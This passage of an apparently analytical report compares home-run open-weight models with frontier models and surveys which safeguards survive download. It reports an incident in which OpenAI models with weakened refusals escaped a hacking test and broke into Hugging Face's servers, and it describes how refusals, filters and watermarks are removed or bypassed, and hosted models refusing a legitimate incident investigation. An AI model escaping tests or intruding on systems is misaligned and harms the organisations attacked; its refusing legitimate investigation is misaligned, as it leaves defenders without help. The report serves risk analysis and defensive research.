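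The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in this conclusion, although US government testers later agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong.

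The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after 19 days without it. The model came back with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often.

Nobody could have done this to a model stored on users' own disks, although a government could forbid people to use it. This is an advantage for a business that depends on a model. But if the government's concern had been well founded, neither the government nor the developer could have cut off access to the model or added a filter. A home computer also would not have replaced what Fable's customers lost, because no model that fits on one was as capable.

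### An investigation that hosted models refused

A month later, an open-weight model proved useful for defence. Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for downloading open models, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, then stole credentials and moved between several groups of servers over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the company wanted language models to help reconstruct the attack.

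Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log of a security incident with leading hosted models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

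OpenAI announced on 21 July that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities (OpenAI, 2026). The company had weakened the models' refusals for the test. It has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. Hosted providers can therefore avoid blocking investigators from organisations they know, but an organisation has to join before an attack to benefit during it.

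Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its experience supports the advice better for companies with large servers than for households, since GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and Hugging Face had the hardware to run it. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be good enough for smaller organisations. A model of that size would fit on a 24 GB graphics card, but Hugging Face reported no test of a smaller model.

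### Who gains least

People who want the best possible answers to occasional questions gain little from running a language model at home. They would pay more for a weaker model, because the models that fit on ordinary machines are less capable than the best hosted ones. People who have a gaming PC and want to generate images gain much more, as do people who have simple tasks involving confidential text.

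Local use also takes some skill. Javat and Kazakov ran the same 4-bit file of an 8-billion-parameter model with two settings of Nvidia's software on an RTX 5090. The model generated 151 tokens per second with one setting and 93 with the other, which was no faster than the uncompressed model in llama.cpp. Nvidia's software also didn't support GLM-4.7-Flash, which was new at the time. A beginner may never learn that a different setting or program would make a model run much faster.

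Local users also depend on the companies that publish weights. Hugging Face's investigators had GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had chosen to release it, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that the American company relied on a Chinese-built model. If developers like Z.ai stop publishing, users keep the models they have, which will fall further behind newer ones. Developers can also publish a small model and keep the large one for paying customers, as HiDream-ai does with its image models.

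Many users also depend on someone else to compress the weights. Javat and Kazakov found that converting even an 8-billion-parameter model to Nvidia's 4-bit format takes more than the RTX 5090's 32 GB of video memory, although the card easily runs the converted model. The card's owner has to wait for Nvidia or a volunteer to convert the model, or use a different format.

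## How far models that run at home trail the best models

Models that run at home trail the best models because the best open model is weaker than the best closed one and is too large for a consumer graphics card. Renting a server gets around the size limit but doesn't close the gap between open and closed models.

### From the frontier to the best open model

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. No model has taken every benchmark, so the index has to estimate how difficult each benchmark is as well as how capable each model is. Item response theory, the usual method for this, assumes roughly that

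expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. Only the differences between scores mean anything. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Globaia, a website that charts the index, explains.

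Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a finding by Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards that the best open models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, they took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier had not been significantly better. The average gap on the index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

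"Not significantly better" is a test that is generous to open models. Emberson and Edwards recalculated the index many times from resampled data and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score on the index itself, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year on this index since September 2024, so 8 points correspond to almost seven months of progress. Six months is therefore probably the better summary of the lag.

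In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) made a similar comparison on 3 December with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which also uses item response theory. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The lag at release is therefore always lower than the average over time.

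These figures cover only models that the public can use. Closed developers often have stronger models they haven't released, so the true gap is larger.

### Why private tests show a longer lag

Another way to measure the lag is to set thresholds on a benchmark, for example at every 5%, and measure the time between the first closed model reaching each threshold and the first open model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

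This method measures how long open models took to reach their current scores. It can't show how long they will take to reach today's best closed scores. If the best closed models have just improved by an unusually large amount, open models may take much longer to catch up than they did last time.

The threshold method, applied to 17 benchmarks in 2026, gave a lag of 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and suggests their developers train harder for the public ones. A developer can do this without cheating, by creating thousands of practice tasks that resemble the benchmark. Published questions can also end up in the training data by accident.

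Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found the same pattern when it revised its main index in October. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight in the new version, version 5. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new tests are also harder, which may explain some of the growth, because harder tests separate strong models more clearly.

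The lag measured on private tests may also be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use other companies that host the same weights. Those companies sometimes set the model up badly, which lowers its score, though this probably doesn't explain a difference of four months.

The lag also depends on the task. It was about seven months on Epoch AI's test of understanding photos of furniture assembly, and six to seven months on cyber tasks, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects that a single number hides such differences. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert expects open models to stay closest in coding, because there is plenty of public code to learn from and a computer can check the results. The new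 index only partly supports this. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line. But on FrontierCode 2.0, where a change counts only if the project's maintainer would accept it, the best open model scored 28% and the best closed one 46%.

### Whether open models are catching up

Between July 2024 and June 2026, the lag between open models and the best models rose and fell without a clear trend. The strongest evidence that open models are catching up comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which applies version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index to models of all dates. The lag at release fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. However, starting from DeepSeek V3 makes the improvement look larger. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, released five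 months before DeepSeek V3, just 71 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1, released a month after it, 130 days behind.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover several years, because developers soon master each one. They instead divide the period into eras and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model in each era. In the era of reasoning models, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

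This is an improvement, but closed developers may have replaced the starting model several times by the time an open model matches it. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 120 days in the one before. Open models can therefore match a starting model sooner and still be just as far behind the current leader. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of starting models is subjective. They add that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work.

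Other measurements show no narrowing. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months in an earlier analysis and four months in 2026. The threshold method shows the lag growing since early 2025 on both public and private benchmarks.

In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't take this very seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's measurement from 3 December shows a lag of three months, so the straight line was wrong and the flat average was the better guide.

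Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete, in hours of human work. Mozilla puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones and says the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. These figures imply that open models would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued, though Dborin's line is a reason for some scepticism about this forecast.

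### From the best open model to one graphics card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far the best models that fit on one top gaming graphics card trailed the frontier. It assumed 4-bit weights at 0.54 bytes per parameter, and set aside about 7 GB of memory for the KV cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GB for the software. That leaves room for 27 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and about 40 billion on the RTX 5090, and Epoch AI set the limits at 28 and 40 billion.

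It then fitted one straight line to the small models' best scores over time and another to the frontier models' best scores, and measured the average distance between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people vote between two answers) | 12.4 months |

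Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 12 months, but warned that it may be longer in real use because developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks. The votes are consistent with this warning, although voters also reward style.

The limit of 40 billion parameters is generous for reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that an answer of 20,000 tokens would need about 16 GB for the cache, leaving room for only 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. Many newer models have smaller caches, so the limit may fall by less today.

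These figures are more than a year old, but the index scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow a newer estimate. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter open model, came out on 25 February 2026 and scored 144.9. The best score had reached 144.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and 147.1 with o3 in April 2025, so the small model was 10 to 11 months behind. But Epoch AI's range for the small model's score is 141 to 151, so the lag could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 months.

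The strongest small model since then is Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes it as easily the most capable model that runs on a consumer machine. The model scored 52 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of 135 open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). The median score in that class was 9.

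Its lag follows from two comparisons:

1. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1. The first closed model to reach that score was GPT-5.4, released on 5 March 2026.
2. In August, Qwen3.8 27B was one point behind GLM-5.2, whose score had risen to 53 on the slightly revised index, according to Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

Qwen3.8 27B was about level with GPT-5.4, or a point below it, five and a half months after GPT-5.4 came out. If it was a point below, closed models may have passed its score a few weeks before GPT-5.4, which would make the lag about six months. Its lag at release was at the short end of Epoch AI's old range. By December, the level it matched was nine months old.

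### The same small model on harder tests

Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on version 5 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports the same score for Nanbeige4.3-33B, which comes from the research team of a Chinese recruitment website. The first row of this table uses Epoch AI's index and the second uses version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Points on the two indexes aren't comparable, but the proportions are informative.

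| Date | Best closed model | Best open model | Open model that fits one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 156.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 148.2 (Kimi K2.5) | 144.9 (Qwen 3.5 Flash) |
| October to November 2026 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 20 (Qwen3.8 27B) |

In the first row, most of the gap is between the closed leader and the open leader, and fitting the model on one graphics card lowers the score by only another 3 points. In the second row, the closed leader is 12 points ahead of the open leader, which is 26 points ahead of the small model. On these tests, model size matters more than whether the weights are public.

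Individual tests show where small models fall behind.

| Test | Best model | A leading open model | Qwen3.8 27B | Nanbeige4.3-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to real software (FrontierCode 2.0) | 46% | 28% | 15% | 11% |
| Expert questions (HLE-Diamond) | 68% | 37% | 15% | 7% |
| Research physics (CritPt v2, hard subset) | 72% | 45% | 4% | 16% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 67% | 67% | 6% | 30% |

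Most of this list involves long tasks or obscure knowledge, the two things that seem to require a large language model. On a separate test of factual knowledge, Qwen3.8 27B answered 17% of the questions correctly. Nanbeige4.3-33B answered 12% correctly and declined to answer 71%.

Tuning for public benchmarks probably explains another part of the fall from 52 to 20, but nobody has measured how much. A third part comes from the new scale, whose harder tests lower every model's score. The lag on version 5 can't be converted into months, because Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models, as Globaia points out.

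But a smaller model can outscore a larger one. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, scores 6, while MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, with half as many, scores 11, according to Artificial Analysis. At 4 bits, the MiniCPM5 model takes up about 8 GB, so unlike Qwen3.8 27B, it fits on an ordinary 12 GB card.

People at home may also get worse results than the published scores. Willison runs Qwen3.8 27B from a 17 GB file with 4-bit weights, and compression at that level usually loses some accuracy. The model also reasons at length, producing 110,000 tokens per task in the tests on version 5. An RTX 5090 can read the 17 GB file, which it must do once per token, at most 105 times per second, so each task would take at least 17 minutes. On a Mac with 614 GB/s of bandwidth, it would take at least 51 minutes. Willison found that the default reasoning setting led to "spectacular over-thinking" and advises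 against it on consumer hardware. A lower setting saves time but probably lowers the score.

### Image models

Image models that run at home are probably closer to the best models than home language models are, but the evidence for image models is weaker. Much of it comes from developers' own tests, which rarely show how far a small model trails the best closed one.

The most independent evidence is that a later version of HiDream-O1-Image placed eighth in Artificial Analysis's voting contest. How good that is depends on how close the scores were. In the voting site Arena's chatbot ranking in August 2026, at most 19 points separated the first model from the tenth, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). With a 19-point lead, the first model would win only about 53% of direct comparisons. If the image contest was equally close, the eighth-placed model was nearly as good as the first.

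In Black Forest Labs' results, its small FLUX 3 Image Klein rated above FLUX.2 pro, the company's own hosted model from about 11 months earlier. This gives only a rough estimate of the lag behind the best models, because FLUX.2 pro may not have been the best image model even when it was new.

Small models are good at rendering text in images. HiDream-O1-Image almost matched its far larger Pro version at this, so a user who wants a poster with accurate text can expect good results at home. The tests don't show whether the poster would look as well designed as one from the best hosted model.

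The claim that home users have near-best image generation is plausible for a single picture from a detailed prompt and weakest for editing, where it is still unproven. Klein edits better than its predecessor, but that doesn't show how far it trails the best closed model. Editing also often requires the model to follow a complicated instruction, keep a face unchanged or keep track of earlier versions, and hosted services can use a much larger language model for this.

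### What a lag in months leaves out

The same lag in months means a larger difference in ability when the frontier moves faster. Epoch AI found that models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, while the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. A six-month lag equals 3 points at the slower pace and 7 at the faster one. The pace hasn't dropped since. The frontier stood at 156.6 in February 2026, and by October two models were above 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is a rise of more than 9 points in eight months, though the scores can shift a little because Epoch AI sometimes recalculates them all.

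The same is true of task length. With closed models' task lengths doubling every 5.5 months, Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean that the best models could complete tasks 2.8 times as long as those that home models could complete. Tracking only the lag would miss this wider gap.

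Measuring the gap in points also has a problem, because the result depends on the choice of tests. In Arena's votes in August, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max was 10 points behind Claude Fable 5, so it would win almost half of their direct comparisons. Voters mostly ask ordinary questions, which the best open and closed models answer about equally well. The gap appears when the task is long or needs rare knowledge.

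For many purposes, the right measure is whether a model can do the task, not how far it trails the best models. A model that can sort letters remains just as useful for that when better models appear. Similarly, a model good enough to help with a particular harm remains good enough as the frontier advances, although defenders may by then have better models too.

### When today's frontier might run at home

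Epoch AI's August 2025 study implied that a model as good as GPT-5, the best at the time, should run on one gaming card between February and August 2026. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model of February 2026 was still about 5 points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Qwen3.8 27B passed GPT-5 on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, 12 months after GPT-5's release and just within the forecast period.

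In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index only two months after GLM-5.2's release. But models a point apart on that index can evidently differ a good deal in ability, so it would be premature to say that the forecast came true more than a year early. On version 5 of the index, Qwen3.8 27B is 12 points behind GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Some of that gap is due to GLM's improvement, but Qwen3.8 27B's very low scores on several tests suggest that it never matched GLM-5.2 at difficult work.

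If the lag stays at 6 to 12 months, a top gaming card should first be able to run a model that matches the best models of December 2026 on public tests between June and December 2027. Matching those December 2026 models on long tasks and obscure facts will probably take considerably longer, and a model that fits on a 32 GB card may never hold enough facts to do so without looking them up.

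## Which safeguards still work after the weights are downloaded

Most of a hosted model's safeguards run on the provider's machines, so they don't apply to someone who has downloaded the weights. Only the safeguards the developer built into the weights remain, and the user can change those too.

### The safeguards on a hosted model

A request to a hosted model can meet up to eight safeguards, roughly in this order.

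| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The provider finds out who the customer is | Gone |
| Input filter | A separate program blocks dangerous requests | The user can leave it out |
| Trained refusal | The model itself declines | Comes with the weights, but the user can remove it |
| Output filter | A separate program checks the answer | The user can leave it out |
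| Logging | The provider keeps a record | Gone |
| Account ban | The provider shuts out an abuser | Gone |
| Later fix | The provider changes the model or its filters for everyone | Reaches only users who install it |
| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | Existing copies keep working |

Trained refusal is the only safeguard that is part of the model. A developer can check people's identities before they download the weights, as Meta did with LLaMA, but this doesn't stop anyone who gets a copy from someone else.

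The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, distinguishes "system-level" safeguards around a model from "model-level" ones inside it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI measured the abilities of three American hosted models with the system-level safeguards switched off. The public can't get those versions, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such safeguards.

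The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its guide *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that people can remove trained refusals quickly and cheaply. A published refusal rate therefore describes only the model as released. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model's refusal rate on harmful requests as 88.9%, counting answers that steer the user elsewhere as refusals. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with prompts and treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

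According to AISI, users can trivially disable the filters that come with a download, but the filters still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and companies can build them into products. A company that hosts an open model for others can also choose to restore all eight safeguards.

Hosted safeguards also fail fairly often. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

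1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, so p ≈ 7%.

Real attempts aren't independent, so this figure is rough. If it is about right, an attacker usually fails several times before succeeding. On a hosted model, each failure gives the provider a chance to notice and close the account, but an attacker running the model on a home computer can keep trying.

### Training models to resist modification

A model might not help with something harmful either because it refuses or because it doesn't know how. Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods intended to preserve refusals, or the deliberate "unlearning" of a subject, when someone else trains the model further.

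The inventors of these methods have often reported that the methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But in tests by other researchers, the best methods withstood only several hundred training steps, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Each step adjusts the weights once and usually uses several examples, so several hundred steps can cover several thousand examples. The gap between the claims and the tests may therefore be smaller than it looks.

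*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because it tested 21 open-weight language models under the same conditions. Five of them were published versions of one Llama model with built-in defences. The team accepted only modifications that lowered a model's score on a general test by no more than 10%, and rated, from 0 to 1, how fully each modified model answered harmful requests. All 21 models reached at least 0.74.

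Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences into three models themselves. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Four barely changed the average score on the two models that had already had safety or chat training. A fifth, called TAR, lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. TAR can also greatly reduce a model's general performance. The version its inventors published scored about 0.18 on a general test before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

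The inventors' claims may have been true, because several of them had designed their defences against weaker attacks. Against a deliberately weakened attack, a carefully tuned defence lowered one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength attack still raised the score to at least 0.82, and someone who has the weights has no reason to use a weaker one.

Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. So as of 2026, no method of this kind reliably keeps refusals in place after release. Hossain and colleagues did not test models that lack the dangerous knowledge in the first place.

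### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The main experiment on such models comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They removed most of the material related to biological threats from the training text of all but one model, which learned from unfiltered text.

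The full filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for words on a list of technical terms. It kept documents with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the main training text.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and decided which ones were really about the unwanted subjects.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged. These documents made up 8.4% of the main training text, and many were harmless.

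The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four choices, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the choices together. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

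The team then tried to undo the safeguard and compared it with circuit breaking, a method that is applied after training and scrambles how the model processes harmful material.

| What the user does | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model further on related biology text | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails far sooner |
| Trains it further on unrelated text | No change | Fails quickly |
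| Supplies the missing information in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Does both further training and supplying the information | Fails | Fails |

Filtering the training data withstood more than ten times as much further training as safeguards added afterwards. A model with both defences resists more kinds of attack than a model with only one, but the combination still failed when researchers retrained the model and also gave it the information that had been filtered out.

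O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very much. The steps used about 300 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the model's original training text, and took about 17 hours on two rentable data-centre processors. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power, since their fairly harmless test material and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. This is an obstacle, but only one person has to overcome it, because others can copy the retrained model.

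A more basic limit is that users can supply the missing information. A filtered model answered well when its prompt contained a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage can also read it without a model's help. But a model may still help a beginner understand it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for answers better than novices do, so a model with no knowledge of a subject may also use a search tool less effectively. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

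Filtering also seems able to remove precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests. In earlier experiments, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Computer security is harder to filter than biology because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Results are mixed even for scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

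### Stronger forms of filtering

Most documents also contain harmless text, so removing a whole document wastes useful material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They replaced each token that a classifier recognised as medical with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it.

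For the largest model, this was far more effective than removing whole documents. An unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with one thirtieth when the filter removed whole documents. The filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and lost only a little ability in biology. It also learned to refuse medical questions, so a developer can use filtering and refusals together.

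Restoring the model to an unfiltered model's level on medical text took 13 times as many tokens of further training as undoing a leading unlearning method. Document filtering had only a 1.5-fold advantage, much less than in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the difference. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs facts to answer exam questions.

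In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents, then used some of them once every 50 steps throughout the original training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much further training each model needed to predict medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
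| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, suppression made the safeguard last 20 times as long, with little damage to the model's performance on other subjects. The advantage also grew with model size, which is encouraging, although the largest model here was much smaller than the ones people run at home. But the safeguard lasted for only 2.09 million tokens of training, about as much text as 20 short novels. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so this would need some 13,000 trillion operations. An RTX 4090 running at 84 trillion operations per second, as one did while training an image model, would finish in under three minutes.

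All these methods depend on labels that show which material is unwanted, and good labels are hard to get for trillions of tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that tolerates more labelling mistakes. The developer steers unwanted knowledge into a chosen group of weights during training, then removes those weights from the finished model. Knowledge from unlabelled harmful examples tends to end up in the same weights. A related method still worked when the labels covered only half of the harmful examples.

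Stephen Casper co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, *TamperBench* and the survey of open problems, so these three works are not independent. But Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, who did not work on any of the three, also found that changes to the original training last longer than changes made afterwards. This is probably the most reliable finding in this area. It is unknown how long a safeguard built into the original training would last in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

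### Filtering for image models

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, on pictures that had passed an automatic filter for adult content. The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. About two weeks later the company released version 2.1, with a looser filter. Anyone who disliked both versions could keep using Stable Diffusion 1.5.

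Later developers have published little about their filters. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for six families of image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. The reports on FLUX and Alibaba's Wan contain one to three sentences on safety filtering. Those on Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video don't mention it, though the developers may still have done some.

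Language model developers publish somewhat more. Six of the ten most downloaded language model families of 2025 came with at least a brief description of how the developer selected data for safety. Reflection AI removed sexual content and personal data from Beam's training text, but left filtering for particular harms for later.

The retraining experiments covered only language models, so they don't show how long a gap in an image model's knowledge would last. Filtering the training images can reduce how much of the filtered content a model produces when used as released, and it keeps out illegal material that web collections sometimes contain. It is much less certain that filtering would stop a determined user.

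### Marks that show AI-made content

Some safeguards are meant to make AI output recognisable rather than prevent it. The simplest is metadata, a label stored in the image file, which is lost when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark is a pattern in the picture or text itself that people don't notice but a detector can find.

A common watermark for text affects how the program picks each token. A secret rule divides the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each position, and the program makes the tokens in one half slightly likelier. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 should come from the favoured half. If a detector that knows the rule finds 140, the result is

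(140 − 100) ÷ √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7

standard deviations above the average, which would almost never happen by chance.

A hosted provider can add a watermark to every answer. But *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains that people who download the weights also choose the program that picks the tokens, and an ordinary program won't add the watermark. The developer has to train the watermark into the weights so that any program running the model produces marked text.

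Marks in the weights don't last well either. *OpenStamp* (2026) compares several on Llama-2-7B, an older language model, and finds that they all weakened as the model was trained further. OpenStamp's own mark lasted longest, though its inventors ran the test. Training a model to follow instructions can also leave the mark strong in general text but weak in answers to instructions, which are most of what people want from a chatbot.

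Users can damage a watermark without meaning to. Casper and colleagues report that quantisation, further training and merging two models can make current watermarks undetectable. Most people who run a large language model at home quantise it simply to make it fit in memory.

There is less evidence on images. *OpenMarkX* includes a demonstration with an image model, but most of its tests are on text. A watermark built into an image generator's decoder will probably disappear if the user switches to another decoder.

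AISI still considers watermarks and metadata useful for studying how AI-made content spreads, because many people never remove them. A mark is good evidence that a picture is AI-made, but almost nothing can be inferred from a missing one, since neither a real photograph nor a picture from a modified local model would have a mark.

### Unsolved problems and irreversible releases

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which concern whether developers can know what they are releasing. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities a model will acquire from its training data, so it might learn a dangerous one from documents that all passed the filter. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, in which case filters would have to become stricter as models grow. There is no standard test of a model's resistance to modification, and a defence that withstands one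 kind of attack may fail against another.

Tracing models after release is also difficult. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights that one model descends from another, but doing this for everything on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. The methods work poorly on models made by merging several others.

A developer can reduce the risk by releasing a model in stages, for example to a small group of testers first. More technical options aren't ready. One is to keep some of the model's layers on the developer's server, but then the user's computer and the server have to exchange data for every token, which is slow, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Another is to encrypt the model so that it works only with the developer's help. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but even Stable Diffusion has about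 a billion.

Once the weights are public, the developer can't take them back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Removing a model from a download site can still slow its spread. AISI also suggests offering a safer replacement, though people who want the dangerous version have no reason to switch.

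A safeguard in the weights also has to withstand attacks invented after the model's release. When researchers got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic could add a filter for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model loses such options "permanently" on release, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It has to decide whether to release the model based on earlier tests, and those tests need to measure what the model can do after someone has deliberately modified it. Of the ten language model families that Casper and colleagues examined, only gpt-oss came with published results of such a test.

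## Sexual abuse imagery and fake nudes made with local image models

Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest example of serious harm that people have caused using only home hardware. A gaming PC can generate realistic pictures in seconds, and no company is involved that could refuse or report the request. The same models can turn an ordinary photo of a classmate or colleague into a fake nude, although many people use websites and apps for that.

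### What investigators have counted

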